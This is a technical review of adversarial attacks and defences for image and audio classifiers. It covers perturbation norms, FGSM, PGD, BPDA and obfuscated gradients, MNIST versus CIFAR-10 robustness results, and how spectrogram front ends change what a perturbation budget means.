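# Why adversarial defences tuned on image benchmarks may not transfer to audio

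## Adversarial attacks, defences and spectrogram models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. A person still sees a cat in the altered picture, or hears "yes" in the altered recording, but the model answers "dog" or "no". Researchers first found the effect in image classifiers, and they developed most defences against it on two collections of very small pictures, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Speech recognisers, speaker-identification systems and sound classifiers share the weakness. Most of these audio models turn a recording into a spectrogram, roughly a picture of the sound, before they classify it, so researchers naturally tried the image defences on them. How well those defences worked depends a good deal on the size of change the attacker may make, the units used to measure it, and how hard the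 testers tried to break the defence.

### Measuring and making a perturbation

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a classifier f and an input x with true label y as an input x′ that is close to x but that f misclassifies. Each input is a list of numbers, either pixel intensities or sound samples. An untargeted attack succeeds if f gives x′ any label other than y. A targeted attack is harder because f must give x′ a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker.

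Researchers generally use one of two norms to measure how close an adversarial input x′ is to the original x. For a perturbation δ = x′ − x, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε may therefore change every number in the input by up to ε. How large a change this allows depends on the scale of the input. On images whose pixels run from 0 to 1, the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031 amounts to 8 of 256 brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, adopted such norms because earlier work had found them reasonable approximations of what people see, but they added that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Audio researchers often also give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) decibels, where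 a higher figure means a quieter perturbation.

The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A model's loss L is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel or sample, the direction of change that does harm. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every number by the full budget in that direction, in one step:

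x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this single step raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the model's score by εmn, so changes too small to notice individually add up across many inputs. One second of sound at the usual sampling rate has 16,000 samples, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST image. By this argument, someone attacking a waveform can combine about twenty times as many small changes, though training may well leave the individual weights smaller.

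Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α in place of one large one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π pulls any number that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful tester runs it from several. The variant without random starts goes by the name BIM, the basic iterative method. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. That conjecture presupposes a gradient worth following, and much of the trouble with defences begins there.

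Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network give the wanted label. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a penalty, which falls to zero once the wanted label overtakes all the others. A binary search over c finds the balance that succeeds with the smallest perturbation. They tested the attack on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image.

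Carlini and Wagner later applied their method to sound in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They took 100 recordings of speech, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and made DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, transcribe the chosen phrase exactly in every case. The perturbation peaked on average 31 decibels below the recording, at about 3% of its amplitude. DeepSpeech first converts the waveform into spectral features, and the attack followed the gradient back through that conversion to the individual samples. Converting sound into something like a spectrogram is therefore not a defence in itself.

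### Defences, and how testers get fooled

Researchers report a defended model's clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, and its robust accuracy, measured on inputs attacked within a stated budget. Robust accuracy measured by running an attack is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it.

Five families of defence recur in the audio literature. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and teaches it to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as two nested problems,

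min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

with the attack solving the inner one and ordinary training the outer one.

Input transformation compresses, smooths or rounds the input before it reaches the model, to try to remove the adversarial perturbation. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction are the usual choices for images, while resampling, median filtering and MP3 compression serve the same purpose for audio. Purification passes the input through a generative model or a codec and gives the classifier the reconstruction. Defense-GAN, an image method, searches the outputs of a generator trained on clean images for the one closest to the input, then classifies that output.

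A detector leaves the input unchanged and rejects it if it looks suspicious. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, a paper on speaker recognition, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) remark that rejecting inputs is itself a form of denial of service. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with independent Gaussian noise added, and takes the majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size can change the result. None of the other four families of defence offers such a proof.

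Testing any of these defences requires an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. An easier method is to create adversarial examples against the undefended model and then run them on the defended one. Joshi and colleagues excluded such attacks from their study because they make the defence look stronger than it is.

Even a tester who attacks the whole system can miss adversarial examples. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight grey levels, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD makes no progress. The tester records a failed attack, although adversarial examples still exist and a slightly larger change would move pixels to the next level. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called this problem obfuscated gradients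 and traced it to three causes. Rounding and similar operations shatter the gradient, random defences make any single gradient unreliable, and very deep computations, such as a purifier that runs a long search, make the gradient vanish or explode.

Their remedy for shattered gradients is the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Write the defended model as f(g(x)), with g the preprocessor. Because g(x) ought to look much like x, the attacker runs the real g on the way forward and pretends on the way back that g does nothing:

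∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

Each gradient step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors cancel out. More generally, the attacker can replace any layer that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Using the approximation on the forward pass too works far worse, or not at all. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the randomness, a technique called expectation over transformation.

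Athalye and colleagues applied these tools to nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, each under the rules its designers had set. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. Filters of the kind that audio researchers later borrowed did no better on images. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) re-implemented six preprocessing defences, including JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, and after 50 rounds of BPDA five had an accuracy below 5%.

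BPDA needs a stand-in that resembles the real preprocessor, and this is a weakness that matters for audio. If a defence changes its input a great deal, the identity function may be a poor stand-in, and the attack then fails for a reason that has little to do with robustness. When the defence is differentiable, an exact gradient through the whole system is a better test. Joshi and colleagues used both methods on the defences that allowed it.

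Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of a broken test:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one;
- an attack without access to the model does better than one with full access;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a larger budget does not bring more success;
- an attack with no limit on its budget still falls short of 100%.

The last is the easiest to check. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the whole input, so an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time is flawed. Passing all five checks still proves little, however. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some form of adaptive evaluation, yet Tramèr and colleagues broke or weakened all thirteen they examined, using only known tools. One of the thirteen was a detector for speech. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence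 needs its own.

### The datasets and the tasks

MNIST is a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges provide 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and recommend the set to people who want to spend minimal effort on preprocessing. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that its pixels are nearly binary, either ink or no ink, which is why people can still read a digit after changes of 0.25. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky divides them evenly among ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck, and sets 10,000 aside for testing.

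*Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) is the closest audio equivalent to MNIST. It contains 105,829 clips of single words, each a second long or less, recorded by 2,618 speakers on their own phones and laptops. The vocabulary has 35 words, but the standard test has labels for only ten commands ("yes", "no", "stop" and so on), plus "unknown word" and "silence". Some papers use an earlier release with 65,000 clips and 30 words, so two accuracies reported on "Speech Commands" may be for different problems.

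ESC-50 covers environmental noise. Piczak's *ESC-50* describes 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, from crying babies to chainsaws, split into five fixed folds for cross-validation. Human listeners classified 81.3% correctly, and the best models now exceed 98%. Piczak also warns that some source recordings had already lost part of their frequency range, and that this loss may correlate with the class. A model could use the missing frequencies to identify the class instead of the sound itself, and nobody knows how a defence that filters frequencies would affect this. LibriSpeech, which OpenSLR distributes, holds about 1,000 hours of English audiobook readings at 16 kHz.

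These collections serve three tasks. Sound classification, which includes spotting spoken commands, assigns one label to a clip and is the task most similar to image classification. Speaker identification also yields one label, the most likely person among the enrolled speakers. (Speaker verification instead decides whether a voice matches a claimed identity.) Joshi and colleagues built their identification task from a 40-speaker subset of LibriSpeech, with about four minutes of speech per speaker for enrolment and two for testing.

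Speech recognition produces a whole sentence, which changes what counts as an attack. Carlini and Wagner point out in their audio paper that an attacker gains nothing by turning "sentence" into "sentense", so targeted attacks are the interesting ones. The usual score is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. WER can exceed 100%, since a recogniser that outputs fifteen wrong words for a ten-word sentence scores 150%.

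### One second of sound through a front end

The front end converts the waveform into the features that the classifier takes as input. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical front end for both Speech Commands and ESC-50.

At 16 kHz a second of sound is a list of 16,000 numbers, stored as 16-bit integers and usually rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The short-time Fourier transform slides a window of 400 samples (25 milliseconds) along the list in hops of 160 samples (10 milliseconds), and measures how much of each frequency the window contains:

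X[t, k] = Σ w[n] · x[160t + n] · e^(−2πikn/1024), summed over n = 0 to 399

The index t counts the windows (also called frames), k counts the frequencies, and w fades the ends of each window. One second of audio gives 98 whole frames, or 101 if the software pads the ends. A transform of length 1,024 yields 513 distinct frequencies about 16 Hz apart, from 0 to 8,000 Hz.

Each X[t, k] is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase. The front end keeps the magnitude, often squared to give energy, and throws the phase away. It then pools the 513 frequencies into 64 mel bands, whose spacing roughly follows human hearing. On one common formula, m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), neighbouring bands lie about 28 Hz apart at the bottom of the range and about 330 Hz apart at the top. Finally it takes the logarithm:

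S[t, b] = log(Σ M[b, k] · |X[t, k]|² + a tiny constant), summed over k

where M holds the weights of the mel bands. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a table of about 100 frames by 64 bands, or 6,400 numbers.

| Input | Numbers | Usual range | ℓ2 norm if every number changes by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0 to 1 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 0 to 1 | 0.55 |
| Log-mel spectrogram, one second | 6,400 | not fixed | 0.80 |
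| Waveform, one second at 16 kHz | 16,000 | −1 to 1 | 1.26 |
| Waveform, five seconds at 16 kHz | 80,000 | −1 to 1 | 2.83 |

The spectrogram is about eight times the size of an MNIST digit and twice the size of a CIFAR-10 image, so an image network can process it with few changes. *Speech Recognition* (2018), a keyword-spotting project on Speech Commands, shrank its spectrograms to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, the same format as MNIST.

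The resemblance does not extend to the perturbation budget, whose meaning depends on whether the attacker changes the spectrogram or the waveform. A change of 0.01 in a log-mel value (with natural logarithms) is a 1% change in that band's energy, however loud the band is. A change of 0.01 in a waveform is 1% of full scale, which a shout would mask but a quiet recording would not. A waveform-space perturbation changes the sound samples, and the front end transforms it before it reaches the classifier. A feature-space perturbation changes the spectrogram itself, and because the windows overlap, the result may not correspond to any playable sound. Park and colleagues insist that a guarantee for one space does not directly apply to the other.

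### Three readings of a failure

If a defence with good results on CIFAR-10 lets attacks through when placed in front of a spoken-word classifier, the change from images to sound is only one possible explanation.

A defence that fails on audio may never have worked on images. Its image results may have come from weak attacks, while the audio experiment happened to use a stronger one. This can be tested by rerunning the original image experiment, with the same dataset and perturbation budget, using an attack designed for the defence. If robust accuracy collapses there too, the audio result needs no separate explanation. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction both failed on images when attacked with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

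The defence may have worked only on images. This claim needs the most evidence, because the defence must have withstood strong adaptive attacks on images and then failed against attacks of similar quality on audio. The audio test must also have been fair, with settings retuned for sound and perturbations small enough that a listener still hears the same word. Moving from images to audio usually changes the dataset, the model and the kind of input at once, so an experiment that varies only the input representation gives stronger evidence than a comparison of two accuracies. Adversarial training is the best candidate for this explanation, since the attacks by Athalye and colleagues did not overturn its image results. Even so, any conclusion that a defence worked on images is provisional, because a single successful attack would refute it and failed attacks cannot rule one out.

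Perhaps nobody has tested the defence properly on audio. Typical signs are an evaluation with FGSM alone, attacks that ignore the defence, a value of ε copied from an image paper into different units, or feature-space perturbations used to support a claim about sound. These flaws can make a useless defence look strong, or a decent one look useless, as when the budget is so large that the perturbation drowns out the speech. Neither result gives much evidence about transfer. To settle the matter, researchers would need to repeat the audio experiment with an adaptive attack and a budget stated in terms of the waveform.

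## From MNIST to CIFAR-10: robustness lost between two image datasets

Defences are much less robust on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, though both are image datasets. A failure on spoken words may therefore have little to do with sound, because a second image dataset might have exposed the same weakness.

### Ten detectors on two datasets

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first attacked the classifier while ignoring the detector, then designed an adaptive attack for each detector. They measured distortion as the average ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation they could find that produced a chosen wrong label. On undefended networks, the distortion was 2.05 for MNIST but only about 0.2 for CIFAR-10, although a CIFAR-10 image has four times as many input values to change.

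The most effective detector on MNIST used kernel density estimation. It looks at the activations in the network's last hidden layer and scores how close they lie to those of training images with the same label. An input that lies far from all of them gets a low score, and the detector rejects it. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to their usual attack:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · [ℓ(x′) + max(−log K(x′) − τ, 0)]

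Here ℓ is the usual penalty, which applies until the classifier gives x′ the wrong label, K is the density score, and τ is the median of −log K over the training images. The new penalty disappears once x′ has a higher density score than half of the training images. This attack worked, but it raised the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit.

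On CIFAR-10 the detector was useless even against an attacker who did not know about it. The adversarial example scored higher than the original photograph in 80% of cases, so rejecting low-scoring images could not help. Carlini and Wagner suspected that the detector was in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had found that such classifiers helped on MNIST.

Another detector relied on a quirk of MNIST. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. Adversarial digits had unusually large weights on the patterns that varied least, because the border pixels of a genuine digit are nearly always exactly zero and an attack leaves small positive values there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew of the detector could evade it by leaving the border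 unchanged.

Defences do not always work better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. A detector based on dropout switches off random parts of the network and rejects any input whose label keeps changing. It caught 75% of ordinary attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still detected 60% of the adversarial examples from the first adaptive attack. A second attack, which had to fool many random versions of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time. Distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST and to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The proportional increase was far larger on CIFAR-10, roughly fivefold, but a perturbation of 1.1 is still invisible in a photograph, while 3.68 is close to visible on a digit.

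Most of the other detectors did little on either dataset. Two of them used a network trained to recognise adversarial examples and caught about 98% of ordinary attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they caught 70% but also rejected 40% of the genuine pictures. Adaptive attacks beat both on MNIST with about 10% more distortion.

Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to "evaluate on more than MNIST" and to use strong iterative attacks instead of relying on FGSM. Some defences that their designers had tested only on MNIST could not detect even FGSM on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for the time being, but expected researchers to need harder datasets such as ImageNet as defences improved.

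### The same training, half the accuracy

Most of these detectors had never worked against an informed attacker, so we can learn little from their failure on CIFAR-10 about what changes between datasets. Adversarial training is more informative because it did work on both, though to very different degrees. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, and it kept an accuracy of 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10 they allowed perturbations only about a tenth as large (8/255, or about 0.031), yet a 20-step attack cut the network's accuracy from 87.3% on unaltered photographs to 45.8%.

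A budget of 0.3 is very large. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, which no classifier could identify. Without an attack, the photographs were not much harder to classify than the digits. With normal training, the same kinds of network reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and 95.2% on CIFAR-10.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in colour, subject matter and the network that suits them, among other things. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, isolated one difference, the distribution of pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, whereas CIFAR-10 pixels take values across the whole range. The researchers made each dataset's pixel distribution more like the other's, while keeping the subject of each picture recognisable.

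To soften the digits, they blurred each image with an averaging filter, then set each pixel to the brighter of its original and blurred values. This kept the strokes white but gave them grey edges, and a wider filter produced more grey. At the other extreme, they rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 and called the result binarised MNIST.

For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes every pixel value towards black or white:

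x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image does not change. Higher levels of p move pixel values towards 0 or 1, and an infinite p rounds every value to 0 or 1. At p = 16, for example, two pixels at 0.49 and 0.51 move to about 0.19 and 0.81. Levels below 2 move values towards mid-grey.

Ding and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on each variant, one normally and one adversarially. They then attacked the adversarially trained network with PGD, using 40 steps and a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, and 10 steps and a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

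| Dataset | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, blurred (width 5) | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, blurred (width 8) | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, greyer (level 1) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
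| CIFAR-10, saturated (level 4) | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturated (level 16) | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Blurring MNIST images barely changed the accuracy of a normally trained network, but it lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one from 95.1% to 83.1%. On CIFAR-10, saturating the images to level 16 nearly doubled robust accuracy, from 43.2% to 79.4%, while the accuracy of normal training fell by only about two points. Beyond that level, the images began to lose information, and the accuracy of normal training also fell.

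The attacks were fairly weak, and the 95.1% for original MNIST would probably drop under the many restarts that Mądry and colleagues used. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole trend. The networks were ordinary and differentiable, and Ding and colleagues altered the images before the attack began, so the model had no rounding step to obstruct the gradient.

They also used a method by Wong and Kolter that trains a network and proves an upper limit on its error under any perturbation within the budget, so the result does not depend on the quality of an attack. On binarised MNIST the limit was 3.00%, with clean accuracy at 97.65%. On the original digits the limit was 37.70%. The limit can be well above the true error, so some of this difference may reflect how easy robustness is to prove rather than how robust the networks are. But the 3.00% limit is proven, which shows that robustness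 to large perturbations is attainable on nearly black-and-white digits.

Robust accuracy can rise even when a task gets harder. On Fashion-MNIST, which replaces MNIST's digits with pictures of clothing in the same format, normal training reached 92.7% accuracy and adversarial training reached 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to black-and-white outlines, the accuracy of normal training fell to 88.3% because the outlines contain less information, but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%. Changing the exposure of CIFAR-10 photographs hardly affected the clean accuracy of normal training, but robust accuracy varied widely. Ordinary differences between cameras could have a similar effect.

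### Why near-binary pixels help

A classifier could resist attacks on binarised digits by rounding each pixel. If every original pixel is 0 or 1 and the attacker may change it by at most 0.3, a white pixel stays at 0.7 or above and a black one at 0.3 or below. Rounding at 0.5 restores the original image exactly, so the attack would not reduce the accuracy of a network that learned to round in its first layer.

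Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested rounding as a defence in its own right. They placed it in front of a trained network and attacked the whole system with BPDA, using a smooth approximation of the rounding. On MNIST, rounding to two levels kept clean accuracy high and raised robust accuracy substantially. They could also certify the result for many images by checking that no permitted change would move a pixel to a different level. So rounding can give real protection on some data even though it obfuscates gradients. On CIFAR-10, road signs and ImageNet photographs, however, it brought no substantial improvement.

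The difference comes from how well the pixel values separate into clusters. Rounding works when the values form tight groups with wide gaps between them, because an attacker cannot push a pixel from one group into the next. Photographs have no such gaps. Suppose a defence rounds 256 brightness levels to eight, about 36 apart, and a photograph's pixels are spread evenly over the range. With a budget of 8, the attacker can push about 44% of them across a boundary. Rounding then amplifies the attack on those pixels, moving each by about 36 levels, over four times the attacker's change.

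Rounding pixels to more levels makes the jumps smaller but puts more pixels near a boundary, while using fewer levels destroys detail that the classifier needs. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the levels to fit each dataset, but these defences failed against BPDA too. They concluded that rounding is unlikely to make a fragile network robust on any but the simplest data.

This also explains why nobody can turn the saturated version of CIFAR-10 into an easy defence. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the attacker had to alter an already saturated image. If saturation were a preprocessing step, the attacker would alter the original photograph first, and moving a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 would produce a jump of about 0.61 in the saturated image. A budget of 8/255 restricts the attacker differently before and after saturation, so the gain in robust accuracy depends on where the budget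 applies.

Near-binary values cannot be the whole explanation. One of two simple explanations Ding and colleagues tested for their results was that pictures with extreme values leave the attacker fewer possible changes, because a pixel at 0 can only become brighter and one at 1 only darker. When they allowed values outside the range from 0 to 1, robust accuracy on the photographs barely changed, falling from 43.2% to 43.0% on the originals and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the fully saturated ones.

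The other possible explanation was that saturation moves the classes further apart. Distance between classes did correlate with robustness, but when they reduced the contrast of original and binarised MNIST until the classes were exactly as close as in a blurred version, the differences in robustness remained. At one such distance, robust accuracy was 91.3% for blurred digits, 94.6% for the originals and 98.6% for binarised ones. They did not find a definitive explanation.

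### An example where only the representation changes

A short calculation by Ding and colleagues shows that such an effect is possible in principle. In their example, each input consists of d numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if the first number is above ½ and 0 otherwise. The best classifier reads the first number and has a clean error of 0.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the label only if the first number lies within ε of ½. This happens with probability 2ε whatever the value of d, because the other d − 1 numbers don't affect the label.

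An invertible map, which loses no information, can rearrange the inputs so that every input with label 1 goes to a point whose coordinates sum to more than d/2, and every input with label 0 goes to a point whose coordinates sum to at most d/2. Each set fills half of the space, so the map can keep the points uniformly spread. The best classifier adds up the coordinates, compares the total with d/2, and again has a clean error of 0.

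The attacker now benefits from every number. Shifting all of them by ε in the same direction moves the sum S by dε, so an input is vulnerable whenever S lies within dε of d/2. The sum has mean d/2. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so the variance of S is at most d/4. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, then gives

P(|S − d/2| ≥ dε) ≤ (d/4) / (dε)² = 1/(4dε²)

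All the remaining inputs are vulnerable, so

robust error ≥ 1 − 1/(4dε²)

For a fixed ε, this approaches 1 as d grows. The bound is a loose one, because the variance of a uniform number is really 1/12. For large d the sum is also close to a normal distribution, which gives a good estimate of the actual robust error. With ε = 0.01:

| Numbers per input (d) | Robust error before the map | Lower bound after the map | Estimated robust error after the map |
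|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST digit) | 0.02 | none (the formula is negative) | 0.67 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 picture) | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 16,000 (one second of sound) | 0.02 | 0.84 | above 0.999 |

The example shows that two representations can contain the same information and allow the same clean accuracy, yet differ enormously in robustness. An audio front end also changes the representation, although it discards information too. The second column shows that a large d does no harm by itself. The last row is not an estimate of the robustness of audio, because uniformly distributed samples would be loud white noise. In real recordings, neighbouring samples are strongly related and most lie well below full scale, and the meaning of a word does not depend on the sum of its samples.

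Real images are not uniformly distributed, which affects how easily classifiers can be fooled. Ding and colleagues prove that if inputs were uniform, with ten equally common classes, any classifier with perfect clean accuracy would be vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5 on at least 94% of them. Carlini and Wagner needed ℓ2 perturbations averaging 2.05 to make an undefended MNIST network give the label they wanted.

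### CIFAR-10 robustness in 2026

Researchers have improved considerably on the 45.8% reported in 2017. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and records a lower figure when a more specialised attack finds one. At 8/255, it lists robust accuracies of 0.0% for a normally trained network and 44.04% for an adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues, so their result has held up well.

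In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Its robust accuracy is lower than the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reached on MNIST against perturbations nearly ten times as large.

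Much of the progress has come from more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and the leading model used another 300 million synthetic ones. This fits what Ding and colleagues observed in 2019. Their adversarially trained network reached a robust accuracy of 90.3% on its CIFAR-10 training pictures but only 43.2% on new ones. Robust accuracy on new pictures kept rising as they added real training data, whereas on MNIST it stopped rising at about 27,000 images.

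A score of 100% is probably unattainable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports a small test in which people tried to label the attacked pictures that the leading model had got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%. A budget of 8/255 is therefore large enough to confuse people on some of these tiny photographs.

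Several higher figures should be treated with caution. With the MeanSparse method added, the leading model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but BPDA lowers this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives only the higher number. Some corrections on the leaderboard are larger, such as one model's fall from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers tried adversarial examples made on the network it was built from. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper, reports 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy for a model that is not on the leaderboard.

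The highest recent figure is 76.63%, from Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network contains simulated oscillators that start in random states, and it was trained without adversarial examples. Because of the randomness, they used a different version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 draws, and they warn against comparing the result directly with the leaderboard's deterministic models. They also ran attacks that use no gradients, which is a sensible precaution for a randomised defence.

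Typical models are well behind the leaders. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard average 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255. Their clean accuracy averages 87.49%, about 7.6 points lower than that of normally trained models with the same or a similar architecture.

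## How the choice of spectrogram changes measured robustness

An audio front end rearranges its input, like the map in Ding and colleagues' example, and may likewise make a classifier easier or harder to attack. The effect depends on whether the attacker alters the waveform or the spectrogram. Some published comparisons of spectrograms do not separate these cases, and some compare models that differed in accuracy before the attack.

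### What a front end does to a perturbation

With windows of 400 samples starting 160 samples apart, each sample falls into two or three windows, so altering it changes all of those frames across the whole frequency range. An attacker who alters the waveform therefore cannot change one cell of the spectrogram without changing others. Editing the spectrogram directly makes this possible, but there may be no sound that has the edited spectrogram.

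Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak (2021), in *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio*, call a spectrogram consistent if some signal produces it. *Consistent ICA* (2020), a paper on separating mixed sounds, explains that the transforms of real signals fill a subspace with only as many dimensions as the signal has samples. One second of 16 kHz sound has 16,000 samples, but its short-time Fourier transform has 98 frames of 513 complex numbers, or about 100,000 real numbers. This suggests that consistent spectrograms are rare. Converting an edited transform back into sound deletes any part of the edit outside the subspace. If the edit pointed in a random direction, only about 16% of its energy would survive. Adversarial edits are not random, so the actual share could be higher or lower.

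The front end also discards phase, so flipping the sign of every sample leaves the spectrogram unchanged. But measured on the waveform, this perturbation is twice as large as the recording, an SNR of −6 decibels. It would exceed a waveform budget, although it does not change the classifier's input and a listener can almost never hear the difference.

Turning an edited magnitude spectrogram back into sound requires estimating the missing phase. The Griffin-Lim algorithm (1984) starts with a rough guess of the phase and repeats two steps. It converts the spectrogram to sound and back, which makes it consistent but changes the magnitudes, and then restores the edited magnitudes while keeping the new phase. If the attacker's spectrogram is inconsistent, the final sound can only approximate it.

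Mel pooling sums neighbouring frequency bins into bands. At the top of the range, neighbouring bands are about 21 bins apart, so energy can shift by one or two bins with little effect on the classifier's input. At the bottom, a 25-millisecond Hann window spreads even a pure tone over about 160 Hz, several times the distance between bands, so a sound that raises one low band also raises others. Pooling leaves about 6,300 numbers for 16,000 samples, so we can no longer conclude from the count above that most spectrograms are impossible, though some still are.

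The logarithm magnifies changes in quiet parts of the spectrogram, because its slope at energy E is 1/E. Adding 10⁻⁶ of energy to a band that holds 10⁻⁶ doubles the energy and raises its natural logarithm by 0.69. Adding the same amount to a band that holds 1 raises the logarithm by only 10⁻⁶, about 700,000 times less.

| Energy in the band | Rise in the logarithm after adding 10⁻⁶ | Energy an attacker can add if the logarithm may rise by 0.1 |
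|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.69 | 0.0000001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |

An attacker with a budget on the waveform gets the most effect per unit of energy in pauses and quiet bands. An attacker with an equal budget for every cell of the log-mel spectrogram can add the most energy where the sound is already loud. The two budgets therefore favour different perturbations, and a model that resists one kind may not resist the other.

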